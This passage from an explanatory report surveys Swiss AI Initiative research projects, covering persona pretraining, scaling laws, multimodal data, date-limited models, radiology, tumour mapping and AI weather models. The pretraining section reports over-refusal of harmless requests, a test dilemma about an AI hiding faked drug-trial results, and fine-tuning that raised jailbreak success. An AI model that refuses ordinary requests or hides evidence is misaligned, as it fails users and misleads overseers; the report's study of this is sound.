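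The essay reports no experiments. The main evidence so far comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which four of the Swiss project's leads (West, Anderson, Aydin and Raj) co-wrote. The paper cites model raising as a motivation and acknowledges Swiss AI Initiative grant 41, but does not name the project.

They started with about 500 million documents, or 500 billion tokens, and used a classifier to rate how harmful each document was. They took all the harmful documents and an equal volume of harmless ones, about a tenth of the total, and had another language model insert a short comment at a random point in each. The comments average 53 tokens and are written in the first person. Each considers the preceding text in light of a constitution, a written set of principles. The same special marker precedes every comment and, later, the assistant's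 replies in conversation. The idea is that the model learns to imitate one consistent character during pretraining, and post-training attaches the assistant to that character.

The team trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. One had comments throughout pretraining, one had them only in the final stage, and one had both. The other two had no comments, and one of them did not learn from the harmful documents. All five then went through the same post-training.

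One test used moral dilemmas unlike anything the training had targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The version with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the version with late comments. Among smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the gap was about 4 points. On hard questions about the constitution, the advantage of starting early grew from about 7 points in the smaller models to about 14 in the larger ones. Against jailbreaks, late comments worked at least as well as early ones.

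The growth with model size is encouraging, but it is based on only two sizes. The models were also too weak for the team to judge their values from free-form answers, so it compared the probabilities they gave to each option. This is very different from testing how a capable AI agent behaves.

The effect was also fragile. The gain on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the style of the comments. Changing the marker before the assistant's replies removed most of the resistance to jailbreaks in all versions, and those with comments lost the most, though the versions with early comments kept their lead on values. Further training on 60,000 chemistry teaching examples raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the version. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

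The main doubt is whether early values would survive reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. Minder and colleagues did not test this. They note that reinforcement learning can erode alignment and that large laboratories now use about as much compute for it as for pretraining. They are working on larger models. Each 3-billion-parameter run would take about 8,500 GPU hours by the same rough calculation as for Apertus, so a large grant could support a much bigger test.

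The experiment also tests only part of the original proposal. The comments made up 0.55% of the training text, and the model still read the original documents in no particular order, so the results support starting early but provide little evidence on having a teacher rewrite everything. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), from a separate group, involves heavier rewriting, for example turning sensitive text into a conversation between a parent and a child. Minder and colleagues compared one of that group's models with their own 1.7-billion-parameter models. The other group's model, which had ten times as much pretraining data, resisted jailbreaks better but refused 33% of harmless requests, compared with 14% to 17% for theirs.

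Another objection, from *Formal Raising* (2026), is that model raising leaves open how anyone could check what values a model has absorbed. Aydin and colleagues had considered it an advantage that nobody would need to write the values down. The constitution in the later experiment at least gives researchers a text to compare a model's behaviour with.

### Languages and compression

The multilingual project led by Bosselut and others is named after a technique called mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every token. In a mixture of experts, parts of the model consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore store more knowledge without more computation per token.

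This could suit a model for many languages, which otherwise compete for the same parameters. Some experts might specialise in a group of related languages while others handle what all languages share. But such specialisation does not always happen by itself. In the mixture-of-experts models of *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, text, images and sound all ended up using the same experts. The project list does not show whether Bosselut's team assigns experts to languages or leaves the assignment to the router.

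FlexLM is about making trained models smaller. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a single large GPU. Storing parameters less precisely is called quantisation. Researchers can also remove the parameters that matter least, or train a small model to imitate a large one. All three methods usually make the model somewhat less accurate. The "targeted" in FlexLM's title may mean that the team compresses a model for a particular task or device, so that most of the lost accuracy is where it matters less. Hoefler and Jaggi are also leads of the Swiss language model project, so Apertus would be a natural model to try this on.

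### Predicting the results of larger runs

Going by its title, the project led by Cevher and others is about training larger generative models, which produce text, images or other data. Choices that work well in a small model can fail in a large one, and trying them out at full size is expensive. Researchers therefore train many small models and fit a scaling law to the results, usually of this form:

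L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other constants describe how quickly the loss falls as the model and its training data grow.

*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* applies scaling laws to optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The team compared AdamW, which most developers use, with four newer optimisers in more than 250 runs, on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Fitting a separate law to each optimiser gave unstable results. For AdamW, the estimate of the coefficient A was 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612 when the team refitted the law leaving out one run at a time.

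The team solved this by fitting the law once, for AdamW, and describing every other optimiser by two multipliers, one for N and one for D. The multiplier for N stayed close to 1, so the newer optimisers' gains came mostly from better use of data. This method more than halved the prediction error when the team used models below 1 billion parameters to predict the loss at 1.5 billion.

| Optimiser | Data multiplier, OLMo-type models | Data multiplier, Llama-type models | Running-time multiplier, OLMo-type models |
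|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 | 1.26 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 | 1.44 |

OLMo-type models trained with SOAP, for example, performed as if they had over two and a half times as much data. Much of that advantage disappears when methods are compared by running time, because each SOAP step takes longer. The last column understates Muon, which had a parameter multiplier of 1.22 in the same fit.

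Cevher co-wrote the paper that introduced Scion, and Alistarh, a lead of FlexLM, is an author of the scaling study. Its authors do not say which project the study's grant belongs to. They report using nodes with eight H100 or B200 processors, whereas nodes in the main partition of Alps have four GH200 chips, so most or all of the runs probably took place elsewhere.

### Mixing text, images and sound

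Foundations of Multimodal Learning, led by Zamir and others, concerns models that handle several kinds of data. Developers often convert images and sound into tokens, as they do with text, and train one model to predict them all. They then have to decide how much of each kind of data to train on.

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* addresses that question, although none of its authors leads Zamir's project and it acknowledges two grants without giving their titles. The team ran 268 experiments on models with up to 8.3 billion parameters, using about 300,000 GPU hours on GH200 chips. It extended the scaling law to account for competition over parameters, the effect of one kind of data on learning another, and repeated data.

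Images and sound are scarcer than text, so developers often show a model the same ones several times. A second pass over the same images helped 63% as much as new images would. A third pass helped 23% as much for images and 43% as much for sound. Training on images strongly interfered with learning sound, while training on sound had no clear effect on learning text or images. Text and images appeared to hinder each other, but a separate analysis found that text helped models understand images but made it harder for them to generate images.

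The team recommends spending compute on new data or a larger model rather than on more than two passes over the same data. But in its own worked example, for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the mix calculated from the law repeats the available audio 5.3 times and leaves out about a third of the text. The example gives all three kinds of data equal weight, so even audio the model has already seen can be more useful than additional text.

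The law predicted loss fairly well on three larger or different runs, with eight of nine predictions within 2.6% of the actual value. The largest of these models had 12.6 billion parameters, though, and the authors warn that converting images and sound into tokens differently could change the numbers.

### Language models without knowledge of the future

Small grants can also support the training of complete models. An economist who wants to know whether news reports could have predicted share prices in 2015 cannot safely use an ordinary language model, because its training text covers what happened next. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* by training a model on web text in date order and saving a copy after each year's text from 2013 to 2024. The 2014 copy was trained on nothing published after that year.

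They acknowledge a small Swiss AI Initiative grant (abs25) and a separate CSCS grant. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. By the rough calculation used above, training it takes about 23,000 GPU hours, which would fit within one small grant.

The 2024 copy averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and reasoning, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT, an earlier model of the same kind. Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding knowledge of the future reduces performance "very little". That conclusion is generous, since Google's Gemma 3 scored 69.2% at about the same size and 58.5% with only 1 billion parameters. Missing years cannot explain much of the gap, because the 2024 copy was trained on text from the whole period. The earlier copies, which a historical study would need, were trained on less text.

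The team also tested the models on financial news from 2014 to May 2020. It used the model copy from each previous December to turn a year's articles into numbers, then used those numbers to build share portfolios. The portfolios had Sharpe ratios, a measure of return relative to risk, of about 1.0 to 1.5, compared with roughly 0.7 for ChronoGPT. The best results came from a version without knowledge of the future, which outperformed the final copy applied to all years. Future knowledge therefore did not inflate the returns in this test, though the team cautions that it used only one set of news and one way of building portfolios.

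## Projects in medicine, science, climate, robotics and education

The ten applied projects on the Swiss AI Initiative's June 2026 list fall into the same five fields as the "verticals" of the first phase. Every first-phase lead for climate, robotics and education now leads a project in the same field, as do two of the three leads for the sciences. None of the three first-phase leads for health leads a medical project on the list.

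| Field | Project | Academic leads |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 3D Vision Language Model for Radiology | Krauthammer, Menze, Nooralahzadeh (Zurich); Vogt, Moor (ETH Zurich); Frauenfelder (University Hospital Zurich) |
| Medicine | Virtual Patient Platform | Bunne, Frossard (EPFL); Michielin (Geneva University Hospitals); Wicki, Levesque (University Hospital Zurich); Bentires-Alj (University Hospital Basel) |
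| Medicine | Clintextualization | Hartley, Keitel (EPFL); El-Assady (ETH Zurich) |
| Climate | Large Foundation Models for Climate and Weather | Schemm (Cambridge); Hoefler, Mishra, Soja (ETH Zurich); Salzmann (EPFL) |
| Science | Multimodal Multitask LLMs for Chemistry and Catalysis | Schwaller, Gulcehre (EPFL); Krause, Jorner (ETH Zurich); Xie (UNSW); Jablonka (Jena) |
| Science | Foundation Models for Modeling the Complexity of Life and Molecules | Schwaller, Brbic, Ceriotti, Correia, Deplancke, La Manno (EPFL); Boeva (ETH Zurich); Grasso (IDSIA); Krymova, Salzmann (SDSC) |
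| Science | Foundation Models for Many-Body Quantum Physics | Carleo, Ceriotti (EPFL); Laio (SISSA); Mazzola, Neupert (Zurich) |
| Robotics | Multimodal World Foundation Models for Physical AI | Alahi (EPFL); Pollefeys (ETH Zurich) |
| Robotics | Foundation Models Bridging 4D Capture and Dexterous Manipulation for Surgical Digital Twins and Beyond | Katzschmann, Tang, Nava (ETH Zurich) |
| Education | Integrating Pedagogy into Large Language Models for University-level Engineering Education in Switzerland | Sachan, Kortemeyer (ETH Zurich); Käser, Jermann (EPFL) |

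The work on radiology, cancer and climate is well documented in papers, but the descriptions below of the other seven projects are inferred from their titles.

### Reading X-rays and scans

At least three radiology papers list the grant code a135. The project's name appears in none of them, but three of its leads (Krauthammer, Nooralahzadeh and Vogt) co-wrote one, so the papers are almost certainly connected to the project. The paper they co-wrote is about two-dimensional chest X-rays, although the project's title refers to 3D scans.

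An X-ray examination often produces several images of the same chest, such as front and side views, along with a radiologist's report. Most training methods treat each image separately, but Laguna, Agostini and colleagues (2025), in *Structure is Supervision*, used the fact that the images belong together. This grouping comes with the data at no extra cost, unlike expert labels, which are expensive.

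Their method, MVMAE, divides each image into 196 small squares and hides 90% of them. One part of the model, the encoder, turns the visible squares into numbers, and another part tries to redraw the hidden ones. Training also penalises the model if the encoder gives very different numbers for two images from the same examination. The quantity to minimise is:

L = L_rec + β · L_align

L_rec is the error in redrawing and L_align is the difference between the views. The weight β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model learns to redraw images before it has to match them. A second version, MVMAE-V2T, also learns to predict the radiologist's report word by word. After training, it needs only the images.

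The team trained the model on about 840,000 images of 227,000 patients from four public collections, then used labelled examinations from three of them (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus and PadChest) to teach it 14 categories, including pneumonia and fractures. For two of the collections, software had extracted the labels from the reports, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that software. The team counted a finding as absent if the report was uncertain or did not mention it.

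The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with a finding above a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

| Model | Training before the labelled examinations | Average AUROC, three collections combined |
|---|---|---|
| MVMAE | Hidden squares and matching views | 87.41% |
| MVMAE-V2T | The same, plus reports | 86.74% |
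| Independent | Hidden squares only | 86.60% |
| CheXagent | Chest X-rays, including 8.5 million instruction examples | 86.25% |
| Supervised | None | 84.83% |
| BiomedCLIP | 15 million biomedical images with captions | 83.97% |

Matching the views therefore raised the score by only 0.8 points over learning from hidden squares alone. The comparison with CheXagent is also uneven, because the team trained only a final layer on top of CheXagent's encoder but adjusted all of its own model. CheXagent still had a higher average across five findings in CheXpert Plus, at 88.1% to 86.9%. Scores for single findings in that collection are unreliable, because its official validation set has 200 examinations and only one case of pneumonia.

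The more useful result for a hospital is that MVMAE needed fewer labelled examinations. It reached an AUROC of about 80% with 5,000, while the version without matching views needed 10,000 and a model with no earlier training needed 50,000. Reports helped only when labels were scarce, which surprised the team.

This work took little computing time. A timed run of 500 passes through the data lasted 5.4 hours on 16 nodes. If each node had four chips, as on Alps, the full 1,200 passes would take about 840 GPU hours, and a small grant could cover 38 such runs. Three-dimensional scans need far more computing time, since one CT scan can consist of hundreds of images.

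The project has expanded to such scans. *RadAgent* (2026), under the same grant code, presents an AI agent that uses software tools to interpret chest CT scans step by step. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers writing reports and locating findings in the image.

This work goes back to the initiative's first phase. *RadVLM* (2025), on a radiology model that users can talk to, acknowledges the earlier grant a02, and Vogt and several others who wrote the X-ray study also co-wrote it. Grant a02 also supported the 2024 paper on intensive care measurements, so it covered quite different kinds of medical data. Its radiology work seems to have grown into a separate project.

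### Mapping tumours

The Virtual Patient Platform aims to help doctors choose cancer treatments by combining microscope images of tissue, genetic data and spatial omics (measurements of molecules and their locations in the tissue). Four of its six leads work at university hospitals.

Tumours with the same types of cells can respond differently to a drug depending on how the cells are arranged. Laboratories can now photograph dozens of proteins in one slice of tissue, with a separate image layer for each protein. But the proteins, equipment and file formats differ from study to study, which makes it hard to train one model on all the data.

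Over two years, von Querfurth, Wenckstern and colleagues (2026), in *spora*, converted 35 such collections to a common format. The combined collection has 13,546 images from 5,477 patients, all at the same resolution, with standard protein names and an outline of every cell. The paper names the Virtual Patient Platform and lists two large-grant codes, a146 and ab007.

The team's best-known model is VirTues, which Wenckstern, Jain and colleagues presented in *The Virtual Tissues foundation model resolves spatial proteomics across scales*, published in *Nature* in August 2026. An ordinary image model needs a fixed set of layers, usually red, green and blue, but VirTues accepts any set of proteins. This is possible because it receives a numerical description of each protein, which another AI model derives from the protein's amino acid sequence. VirTues can therefore use a protein that was missing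 from its training data, especially if the data included similar ones.

VirTues learned by filling in hidden parts of images. When the team hid one protein's entire layer, the model's reconstruction had an average correlation of 0.70 with the real layer. Substituting the layer of the most similar visible protein gave about 0.50. Accuracy fell considerably for proteins the model had never seen.

The result closest to medical use concerns triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form of the disease. The team studied biopsies taken from 111 patients before chemotherapy and immunotherapy. It used VirTues to sort the cells into many small groups and picked four, two typical of patients who later responded to treatment and two typical of those who did not. Together, the four groups predicted response with an AUROC of 82.3%, about 5% better than an earlier predictor based on the same patients.

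That figure is probably too high, because the team chose the four groups for how well they predicted response across all 111 patients, then tested the combination on random subsets of the same patients. A second set of patients provides a fairer test, though only of survival, since it has no data on response to immunotherapy. In that set, 21 of 45 high-risk patients relapsed or died, compared with 3 of 33 low-risk ones. VirTues scored 0.628 on the concordance index, which measures how well a method ranks patients by risk, while the best existing system scored 0.606 to 0.608 and guessing would score 0.5.

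The evidence so far is too limited for VirTues to guide treatment. Wenckstern and colleagues want trials that follow new patients before any clinical use. In EPFL's *AI model maps tumor tissue to improve cancer care*, co-author Michielin is more eager, calling its use in tumour boards, where specialists meet to discuss treatment, a "natural next step".

It is unclear whether the Swiss AI grant supported VirTues. The team trained the model on GH200 chips, the type in Alps, and three of the grant project's leads co-wrote the paper. But *AI-powered virtual tissues from spatial proteomics for clinical diagnostics and biomedical discovery*, an early version of the paper, appeared in January 2025, before the first open call. EPFL links the model to "Virtual Patient Labs", a five-year project for which Bunne won a prize in 2026, and does not mention a compute grant. Perhaps the grant supported only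 the later, larger training runs.

VirTues also does well in spora's tests, beating KRONOS, a rival model, by between 21% and 72% in all nine direct comparisons on classifying cells. However, the same group built both VirTues and the tests, and the average lead was only 6% in the *Nature* paper, where the team had retrained KRONOS on suitable images. Three models from other groups did poorly in the tests. They are meant to predict proteins from stained slides that hospitals make routinely and cheaply, but their predictions had almost no correlation with the real measurements.

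The title of the remaining medical project, Clintextualization, could refer to putting clinical information in context or to turning it into text. Either would suit a language model that works with patient notes.

### Open release and patient records

Medical projects have to reconcile patient privacy with a programme built around openness. The Swiss AI Initiative's autumn 2026 call lists both "open-source, open weights, open data" and compliance with regulations among its seven criteria. Proposals need to match only "several" of them, so a team that cannot publish its data can still apply.

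The simplest solution is to use records that others have already released, as Laguna and colleagues did, but all four of their collections come from outside Switzerland. X-ray machines, patients and reporting habits differ between hospitals, so the model would need testing on Swiss patients before anyone in Switzerland could rely on it. The project has a lead at University Hospital Zurich who could help with the testing.

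Von Querfurth and colleagues released data on real patients, but only from studies whose licences allow it. They replaced names with codes (pseudonymisation). Many records still include age, sex, smoking status, treatment or survival, and each keeps the patient code from the original study so that researchers can look up the earlier results. These details make the data far more useful but also make it easier to identify someone by combining sources.

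VirTues is only partly open. Its makers published the trained model and nearly all the data, but the licence for one collection prevents them from sharing it. The 111 patients in the immunotherapy result come from that collection, so anyone repeating the analysis has to request the data from the original researchers. The released model was also trained on that collection. Publishing a model in place of its data is a common compromise, but an imperfect one, because models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

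The most sensitive records may have to stay on secure systems, like the one the intensive care researchers used, instead of going onto a shared supercomputer.

### Weather models beyond two weeks

The climate project has the clearest link to the first phase. Benedikt Soja has joined the four original leads, and a paper from May 2026 acknowledges both the old grant, a01, and a newer one, a122.

AI weather models learn from decades of weather data. They take the current state of the atmosphere, including temperature, wind, pressure and humidity, and predict the state a few hours later. To look further ahead, they use each prediction as the input for the next. They now beat conventional simulations on standard measures for forecasts up to about 15 days ahead, but over longer periods small errors can build up until the output is nonsense.

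Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine leading models for two simulated years from 1 January 2021. They compared the output with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and measured three kinds of failure:

- A model blows up when its highest or lowest value anywhere on Earth grows exponentially over 30 days.
- It loses the seasons when the strength of its largest weather patterns, over 5,000 km wide, differs from ERA5 by more than the historical range for at least 45 days.
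- It drifts in fine detail, which the team measured as the energy in patterns under 250 km wide, divided by the same energy in ERA5. A value below 1 means the output is too blurred and a value above 1 means it has false detail.

The table gives the results for air temperature two metres above the ground.

| Model | Parameters | Days until blow-up | Days until loss of seasons | Fine detail (ideal: 1) |
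|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1.3 billion | None in 730 | None in 730 | 0.8 |
| SFNO | 289 million | None in 730 | None in 730 | 0.8 |
| DLESyM | 3.5 million | None in 730 | None in 730 | 0.03 |
| Pangu | 256 million | None in 730 | 181 | 0.7 |
| FuXi | 4.7 billion | 431 | 185 | 2,000 |
| GraphCast | 36.7 million | 360 | 228 | 3.7 |
| GenCast | 57 million | 76 | 96 | 1.0 |
| AIFS | 253 million | 41 | 599 | 0.6 |
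| FourCastNet | 75 million | 8 | 60 | 900,000 |

Model size does not explain the differences, since the largest model became unstable and the smallest did not. The instability in GraphCast and AIFS began as false detail at small scales, which then spread to larger ones. The team tested this explanation by adding random noise to the starting data. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and went on to produce realistic weather, while the error in GraphCast grew exponentially. Aurora also recovered when the team started it from a picture of a cat.

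The team found no sign that the models were replaying their training data, which might have explained how a model can turn a picture of a cat into weather. Aurora and SFNO produced different weather from each random start, and their output was not unusually close to any one day in the training data.

The models depend heavily on the date they are given, however. When the team gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January but told them it was 1 June, both models' forecasts shifted to summer conditions within days. This makes the results less encouraging than the table suggests. Stable models generate plausible weather for the time of year, but the study does not show that they can predict the weather on a particular day months ahead.

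The team also trained smaller versions of Aurora to find out what makes it stable. Most changes to the design had no effect. Without the date, the model was stable but had no seasons. The same happened when the team shrank it from 113 million to 21 million parameters. The version with the coarsest map and 24-hour steps reproduced the seasons best. People who build models for climate research usually give up detail for stability too.

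For climate research, the models also need to simulate extremes accurately. In ten-year runs, Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM produced believable hot and cold spells, but none matched their frequency in ERA5, and hot spells in Aurora and DLESyM were too mild. Lehmann and colleagues did not consider climate change and do not expect models trained on past weather to remain realistic in a warmer world.

The first-phase grant a01 also supported the 2025 work on regional forecasting with MeteoSwiss. A regional model covers a limited area in much finer detail than a global model, which supplies the weather at its edges. The finer detail matters in the Alps, where neighbouring valleys can have different weather. Through MeteoSwiss, the researchers can draw on the experience of people who issue forecasts every day.

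### Chemistry, living systems and quantum physics

Schwaller's chemistry project is about language models that handle several kinds of chemical data, probably including written descriptions, molecular structures and laboratory measurements. The term "multitask" suggests that one model would do jobs that now need separate models, such as predicting a reaction's product or proposing a catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up).

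The project on life and molecules has ten leads, more than any other on the list. Its title covers everything from single molecules to living organisms, so the data could range from protein structures to gene activity in cells. A model trained on all of it might predict, for example, how a change to one molecule affects a whole cell. The breadth is also a risk, because ten groups may build several largely unrelated models.

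Many-body quantum physics studies large numbers of particles that influence one another, such as the electrons in a material. An exact description of n particles with two possible states each needs 2ⁿ numbers, or about a million billion for 50 particles. A neural network can approximate that description with far fewer numbers. Physicists usually train a new network for each system, but a single foundation model could cover many systems. They can also train it on the equations themselves, so this project may need little experimental data.

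### Robots and engineering students

A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an action. A robot can use a good one to simulate a movement before making it. Alahi and Pollefeys's project probably feeds video and other sensor data into such a model, perhaps including the first-person footage that the robotics partners wanted to use in the first phase.

Katzschmann's project links robot hands to surgery. "4D capture" means recording three-dimensional shapes as they move over time, and a digital twin is a computer copy of a real object or process. The team could record how soft tissue, instruments and surgeons' hands move, build a digital twin of the operation, and let a robot practise on it. Recording real operations would again raise the problem of patient data.

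The education project adapts language models to engineering courses at Swiss universities. A general-purpose model tends to solve a student's exercise, while a good tutor asks questions, gives hints and lets the student find the mistake. The training data would probably include course materials and examples of good tutoring. Researchers can automatically check a model's answers for correctness, but they need trials in real courses to find out whether students learn more from it. ETH Zurich and EPFL teach thousands of engineering students and could run such trials themselves.
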